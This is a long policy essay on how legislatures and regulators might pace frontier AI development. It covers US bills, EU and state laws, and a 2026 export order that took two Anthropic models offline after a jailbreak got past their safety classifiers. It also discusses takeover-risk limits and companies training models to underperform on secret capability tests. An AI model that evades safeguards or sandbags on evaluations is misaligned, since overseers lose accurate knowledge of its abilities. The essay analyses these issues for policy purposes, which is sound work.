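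The record so far gives little reason to expect Congress to act quickly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model without taking part in federal testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A year later, the same senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

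Some members doubt that waiting will help. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, wrote on X that technology executives write their own rules and fund politicians, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". Yet the bills became tougher between June and December, and the leading proposals no longer included the override of state laws that was central to the June draft. Companies may influence Congress, but they didn't get everything they wanted from these drafts.

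### Other legislatures

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to add some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. More than four years passed between the proposal and the first duties on these models. At METR's long-run rate, the length of tasks AI could complete grew about 250-fold in that time.

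Other parts of the Act will take longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The proposal didn't change the dates for the duties on frontier models. Those duties can affect whether a company may sell a model in Europe, but they don't set how fast a company in San Francisco trains the next one.

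California moved faster. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it. A weaker bill, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York also ended up with a weaker law than its legislature first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban, and it takes effect in January 2027.

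Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York both passed their laws by giving up the power to stop a model, so the time they took may be a poor guide to how long a law on the pace of AI development would take.

California will soon be a better test. On 7 December 2026, state legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). They also want to station independent auditors inside frontier companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Most leading American developers are based in California, so the moratorium could reach nearly as far as a federal law, unless companies moved the research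 elsewhere or Congress overrode it. If it followed SB 53's timetable, the moratorium would take effect in January 2028.

Britain has waited the longest for legislation and made the least progress. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not published a bill.

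### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can act much faster than this. On 20 September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. The Senate passed a revised bill two days later, the House passed it on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion, just over a week after Senate leaders introduced it. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days.

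| Law | First formal proposal | Enactment | First binding effect | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| US bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | Same day | 13 days |
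| CARES Act | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | Same day | 8 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | Same day | 6 days |

Fear helped, because legislators could see markets fall or deaths rise from one day to the next. They also had proposals ready to vote on. British officials had drafted a pandemic influenza bill after a 2016 exercise exposed gaps in the country's plans, and they adapted it for the new virus. And the laws relied mainly on existing institutions. The US Treasury already had ways to send money to banks and taxpayers, whereas a new AI regulator would still need to hire staff.

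The mistakes were large. Congress imposed tax penalties on executive pay at companies that sold their assets through auctions, but the Treasury held no auctions because within weeks it had decided to invest in banks directly. In the first months of the CARES Act, the government sent nearly 1.1 million payments to dead people, according to congressional auditors. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that more than $200 billion of pandemic loans were potentially fraudulent. In Britain, the first official review of prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act found that all 44 were wrong.

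Even a few days of debate corrected some errors. Paulson's draft would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Congress removed that clause, added an oversight panel and a special inspector general, and released the money in stages. The British Act put a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping them. An emergency AI law could copy both limits with little delay.

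AI has not yet produced an emergency of this kind. The July break-ins had named victims and an identifiable cause, but most voters felt no harm from them, and two months later Congress had not agreed on a text. An emergency statute may therefore come only after an accident serious enough to frighten the public. That would be soon enough for a danger that builds up through repeated smaller incidents, and a bill drafted and debated beforehand would help. But if the first serious accident were a permanent loss of control, a statute passed afterward would be little use, so officials would need to have the power already.

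### Who advises the legislators?

Legislators who write a limit on AI capabilities need someone to tell them whether it measures the right thing. Until 1995 Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house agency with around 140 permanent staff that produced some 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The Republican majority elected in 1994 ended its funding to save about $20 million a year, and the House also cut its committee staff by about a third. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since built up a technology assessment team, but it has many other duties.

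The bills show why Congress needs experienced technical advisers. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a covered system by what its compute would cost, so as computing gets cheaper, a system must use more of it before the law applies. Annual updates could correct this, but they could not correct the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold in the same way. An experienced technical adviser might have caught that problem before the bill was introduced. Outside critics have fewer chances to catch such errors when Congress is in a hurry.

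Schiff complained more bluntly about his colleagues, writing in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI and was "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same."

The Senate did try to educate itself through a year-long bipartisan review led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader. The review ended in May 2024 with a report rather than a statute, and recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards (Jalonick, 2024). Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a centre on AI policy, objected at the time to its off-the-record meetings. Closed meetings may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they also make it hard for the public to tell whose answers the senators relied on.

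Several senators now want a permanent committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported one such call in September. In a November letter, Hickenlooper proposed a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, proposed a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

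Elissa Slotkin has a more specific model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee could send bills to both houses, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully and currently informed. An AI committee with the same rights could see companies' evaluation results as the regulator received them, without waiting for a hearing. But the atomic committee came to champion the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would run the same risk, especially if its members depended on companies for technical explanations. Funding independent staff would probably do more to prevent this than choosing between a select and a joint committee.

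### The case for taking time

When senators discussed AI with company leaders in 2023, Schumer said, "If you move too slowly, the horse is out of the barn," but that moving too quickly risked getting the law wrong, Kiowa County Press reported. According to an article in Lawfare, early rules can favour established firms, which can best afford to comply. When new companies stay away, the public loses inventions it will never know about, and these losses are hard to reverse because nobody can identify them.

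The EU's experience offers some support for legislating slowly. If European legislators had passed the Commission's text within 18 months, they would have finished just before ChatGPT appeared, and the law would have had no rules for the models now causing most concern. The delay let them add those rules, though it is less clear that they needed almost three more years to bring them into force.

Debate also gives people outside the industry time to find out what a bill would do and object to it. The June attempt to override state laws would probably have been harder to stop in a two-week emergency. A law on the pace of development that both parties support is also more likely to survive the next election, which matters if companies are to plan around it.

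These are good reasons to take time over who receives a power, what limits it and how a company can appeal, but weaker reasons to repeat the process every time a detailed technical limit needs changing. In defending the original FRONTIER Act, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praised the bill for leaving detailed standards out of the statute so that practice could change with the technology. As with any wide discretion, voters would then have less direct control over the actual limit.

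The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is harder to justify on democratic grounds, because it would come after Congress had finished debating. Officials would need some of that time to write rules and recruit evaluators. Congress could shorten the wait by funding CAISI's staff and testing now, without first agreeing on how fast AI should develop.

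## What happened when the US executive used powers it already had?

While Congress was still drafting bills, the Trump administration used an export law Congress passed in 2018 to force a frontier model off the market in about a day.

The order covered two Anthropic products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it offered the product only to a small group of approved partners, for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for general use, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection.

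### Eighteen days in June

On Thursday evening Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic left them running. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

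In that letter Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

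Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both.

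Anthropic's side of the bargain, as described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), does not limit how fast the company trains its next model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

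Lutnick conceded less in his final letter, which the law firm Spencer Fane analysed in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). He kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Neither side has disclosed the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments.

### Was the model dangerous?

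Anthropic and the government disagreed about what Amazon had found. Anthropic said the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

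*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarised a post in which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion.

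Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing unit. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

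The dispute is partly about what to measure. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished an incremental-risk standard, under which officials ask what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, from a capability standard, under which a dangerous ability is enough even if other models share it. Anthropic's eight comparisons nearly settle the matter in its favour under the incremental standard but are irrelevant under the capability standard. Hoefer thought critics dismissed the capability standard too easily, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

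The administration never said publicly which standard it had used. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The administration may therefore have worried less about the flaws Amazon's researchers found than about what a better jailbreak would unlock next. That would be a respectable reason for acting, and Anthropic could have answered it if the letter had included it.

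### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company, without first consulting the public, that it now needs an export licence for something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

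The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order applied equally to users in Britain or Japan, a mismatch that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls odd.

A bigger difficulty is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model. Under the export rules, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered such use.

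The government can answer that access makes distillation possible, and so may give away part of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, added that some model replies might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. He thought the legal authority was plausible overall, but doubted that it covered a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate.

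A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to stop.

### Requests and voluntary agreements

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the administration asked it to narrow the launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). No law required this. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was acting "at their request" and that the process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its two best models for refusing a similar request. DW was reporting the end of the delay by early July.

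An official route for such reviews already existed, at least on paper. In the White House order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A company can keep using the model for its own research during the review.

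The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement. This didn't strictly contradict the order, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, but companies could no longer take much comfort from the disclaimer. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

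After the summer's security incidents, the administration went back to seeking voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls during training and deployment, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished.

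In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and military messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. A pause would have stopped work in one field without delaying the next general model.

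| Action | Legal force | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary for developers | Release |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Use of released models, including by Anthropic's foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Request | Release |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None | Oversight of training and deployment, but not their speed |
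| Cryptography request, reported in December | Request | One field of research |

The executive never ordered a company to train more slowly. The June order may even have helped research a little, because it freed the computers that had been serving Fable 5 to customers. The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals address this problem by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers.

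### Could existing law reach training?

Export law might apply even when a company trains a model in an American data centre and sends nothing abroad, because letting a foreign employee handle the model's weights could count as an export. The weights, the billions of numbers that make the model work, are the clearest case of controlled technology, as Rozenshtein argues. Frontier companies depend heavily on foreign employees, so an order covering the weights of an unreleased model could take many of them, including safety researchers, off the project and slow it considerably.

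The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In principle, the president could direct computing power to defence projects and leave less of it for training. However, Congress wrote the act to increase production, and it restricted presidents' power to use the act to control the general distribution of goods in civilian markets. Presidents have made little use of the act on AI training. In October 2023 Joe Biden relied on it to make companies report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Nobody had asked a court whether the act could support a limit on training.

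Emergency economic powers look weaker still. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. A training run by an American company does not fit that description well. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Judges who read "regulate" that narrowly would probably not let a president use the act to pause training.

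The Supreme Court also ended the general practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). That would hurt the Commerce Department in an argument over the meaning of "release". But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge agencies in court. A company would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or lay wholly outside the department's powers, and both arguments are hard to win.

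The AI Futures Project nevertheless believes that the US government could require companies to pace frontier development today, "with essentially no further preparation". The group says little about which law would permit this. It mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to control the supply of compute, and concedes that some of its proposals, such as an agency with the power to compel audits, may need legislation from Congress.

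The events in June support this claim more strongly than the statutes do. Lutnick's legal case was doubtful, but Anthropic complied within hours. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an open fight with the administration could have stood in the way. The order also ended before a judge had much chance to examine it. A president who wanted a training pause of a few weeks could probably get one the same way.

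A six-month pause would be different because companies would have time to sue and a strong reason to do so, and the objection that no statute clearly allows such an order would then carry a lot of weight. Compliance would also be harder to check, because only people inside a company can see whether a training run has stopped, whereas anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone. All of this assumes a president who wants to slow AI down, and Trump has said he doesn't.

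### Was it fair?

The administration's best defence is that a hearing takes time. Officials told reporters that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group called a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative move, because it stops the possible harm first and leaves the technical argument for later. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks believed, attackers could have used the model during the few weeks that legal procedure would have taken.

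This justifies the Friday letter better than it justifies the following 18 days. By the next week officials had Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply, and they could have said what worried them and what would satisfy them. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for the evidence and the criteria for lifting the order, and whether the department had judged every company's models by the same standard and had followed the consultation process that the export law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler answered in July that letters like the Friday one didn't need the review by other departments that licences get.

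Anthropic's history with the administration made the silence look worse. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was fighting that label in court. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Sacks denied any connection. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the talks went more smoothly with Amodei in the background and his co-founder Tom Brown meeting Lutnick. The evidence for a grudge is mixed, because OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, faced restrictions two weeks later, though it received a request rather than the threat of prosecution Anthropic faced. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether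 the models or the politics explain the difference.

People outside the United States had even less say. A British member of parliament said hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5 before it was switched off, and French politicians called the shutdown a warning about depending on technology that another country can cut off. The order affected these users but not Kimi K2.7, which could perform the same exploit.

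It may also have damaged the government's sources of information. Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that laboratories might now be less open with officials. Anthropic promised more access afterwards, though under threat of another order. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

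## Could a standing regulator adjust the speed?

In June the Commerce Secretary took two Anthropic models off the market in about a day, without publishing a standard the company could meet. A standing regulator could act almost as quickly under published rules. Congress would authorise the agency once, setting what it may limit and how far, and the agency could then adjust the limit as the evidence changed.

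British banking already has a rule of this kind. Banks must hold an extra layer of capital, called the countercyclical buffer, and a committee of the Bank of England sets its size as a percentage. Without a vote in Parliament, the committee cut the rate from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic arrived, and raised it back to 1 per cent in December 2021. The cut took effect immediately, and banks had a year to comply with the increase.

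American agencies usually take longer, because they must propose a binding rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Congress can allow a faster process. Under US drug law, officials can issue an order putting a new substance under temporary control 30 days after publishing a notice. The order lasts up to two years while the ordinary process runs.

An AI statute would also have to define what the agency controls, and advocates have been vague about that. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that unless this is worked out, policymakers will turn to a flawed version. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, which set out four options in August after, by its own account, less than a week's work.

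### A pause, or a limit on research computing

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company has not released. A regulator could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Inspectors would check how the chips were used and would not have to evaluate any model. Companies could still prepare for the restart by generating training data, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Officials would have little discretion over individual firms, though they would have wide discretion over when the ban began and ended. The group sees it as a stopgap until rules that permit some training are ready.

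Those rules could set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In the group's main example, a company must use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also yield methods useful for capabilities, worth another 5 per cent, so capabilities research would in effect get 10 per cent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes an illustrative company disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64 per cent.

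Larsen and Dean explain how a regulator could check what share of its computing power a company uses for capabilities research. The company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them. Sorting is the weak point, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company knows far more about its research than the auditor does.

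Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to solve this. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would pay the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. But companies would be reluctant to use their best production code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

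A firm could get around the customer minimum by selling computing time to another company that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back, or by training on its own customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices. It thinks staff interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough to catch cheats, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

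The same percentages would apply to every frontier company, so an administration could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked. An agency deciding whether to change them would need to know how fast capabilities were growing, perhaps from Epoch's index with some secret tests added. Companies might train models to do badly on those tests. The group expects auditors to detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

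Another drawback of a percentage cap is that it grows with the company. If a developer doubles its compute in a year, 5 per cent allows twice as much research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests avoiding this by fixing the limit at zero or 10 per cent of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the most rapid phase of AI improving AI. The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the delay from a constant share would come while models were still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less.

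### Making companies research with older models

Instead of regulating compute, a regulator could restrict which models companies may use to build new ones. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Based on METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks models can complete has grown since 2023, a nine-month-old model could handle tasks about a quarter as long as the newest model could.

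The regulator would need to establish when training ended and whether a given use of the model counts as AI research. A company might dispute both. It could present a substantially better model as an update to an old one, or describe research as testing. Exemptions for safety work and monitoring would make the rule more sensible but also easier to abuse. Apart from these questions, the regulator would have little to decide except the number of months.

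Under this option, customers would get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, so the public would have a better idea of what AI could do. The option also has an unusual political advantage, because it places little burden on a company if AI contributes little to research. Someone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore has less reason to object. The rule would slow development most if that person turned out to be wrong. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

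### A ceiling on risk

The last option is to limit danger directly. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's activities over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and stop any company whose average exceeds the limit.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of about 1 per cent a month on existential risk. It supposes that 18 months at full speed through the most dangerous period would carry a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent without letting China get ahead. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and an independent risk of 0.94 per cent in each gives a total of 40 per cent. But a slowdown would presumably lengthen the period. If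 the period lasted 30 months, the monthly limit for each company would have to fall to 0.57 per cent to keep the total at 40 per cent.

Aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They can work with such a number because engineers have long records of how parts fail. No such record exists for AI takeovers, and METR's existing risk reports on AI companies give no numerical probabilities. A risk limit for AI would therefore involve far more discretion than the other options. A firm could evade it without falsifying anything, by pressing assessors for a more favourable judgement that nobody could prove wrong.

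A risk ceiling would also give companies the best incentives, at least in theory. A company could earn permission to go faster by using a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved. Under a compute limit, it would gain nothing from these steps. The August proposal therefore calls the risk ceiling the ideal regime, if officials could run it competently.

In November Westover argued on the same blog that they could not do so yet. He doubts that anyone can convincingly show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so approvals would depend on "unprincipled judgements" made under heavy commercial pressure. He also points out that an unapproved model can still do harm, since a foreign state might steal it, and that a company that expected bad test results to halt its work would have a reason to test less. He prefers a six-month version of the older-model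 rule or a compute limit until the science of risk assessment improves. That seems right for the next year or two, because an agency could start counting months and chips almost immediately.

### From aviation to banking

The regulatory model Amodei favors has changed as he has grown more worried about speed. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed outside testing of any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

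Aircraft certification is a poor model for controlling the speed of AI development. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take five to nine years to approve a new type of aircraft, but it does not control when Boeing starts designing the next one. Under the June proposal, a company could likewise have kept training models while it waited for permission to sell.

By November, Amodei also wanted regulators to inspect what happens inside the company. His outline of legislation requires a risk assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators embedded in the company would check that its safeguards worked as described. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary,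 secretive judgement calls", according to the passages Lifland quotes.

The adjustable part of the outline is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The wait resembles the nine-month rule but is much shorter. At METR's rate, a model 60 to 90 days old can manage tasks 62 to 73 per cent as long as the newest model can. The legal wait would be several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

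Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wait applies only to a "significantly" better model, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might seldom have to wait. To prevent this, the statute would need to count the total improvement since the last wait.

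Amodei also wants capability thresholds that a company may cross only when its safety and security have improved to match. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) describes the combination as something close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run without showing that danger was imminent. That would go well beyond the emergency orders in the original FRONTIER Act. In September Amodei also considered capping the compute used for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward safer models. Thresholds are the kind of rule that depends most on expert judgement, and Westover's group was warning at the same time that the experts aren't ready.

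### Who would do the measuring?

No existing public body could run such a system yet.

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
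| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Can demand documents and access for tests | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

CAISI's funding would pay for about 33 people if each cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, with nothing left for computing or secure offices. The British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. But it lacks legal power and depends on companies' goodwill, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

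The EU AI Office has the legal powers the other two lack. It is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer, test a model through its ordinary interface or its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. If testing raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

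These powers concern models that companies put on the European market, so they would largely not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The Office's staff also have many duties besides examining frontier models, including helping to carry out the rest of the Act and promoting the use of AI in Europe. A threat to withdraw a model from such a large market might still persuade a company to delay a release, but the Office has no waiting period or similar control that it could lengthen or shorten.

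In a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan examined OpenAI's June blueprint. She found that it would let companies release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, which would leave them least restrained when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests either tying CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a short extension when it misses a deadline.

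The number of models makes this a practical problem as well as a drafting one. If five frontier developers each released a model every two and a half months, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a regulator would receive about 24 a year. If each examination took six weeks, the regulator would be working on nearly three at any time. Amodei's plan would add internal models to that workload.

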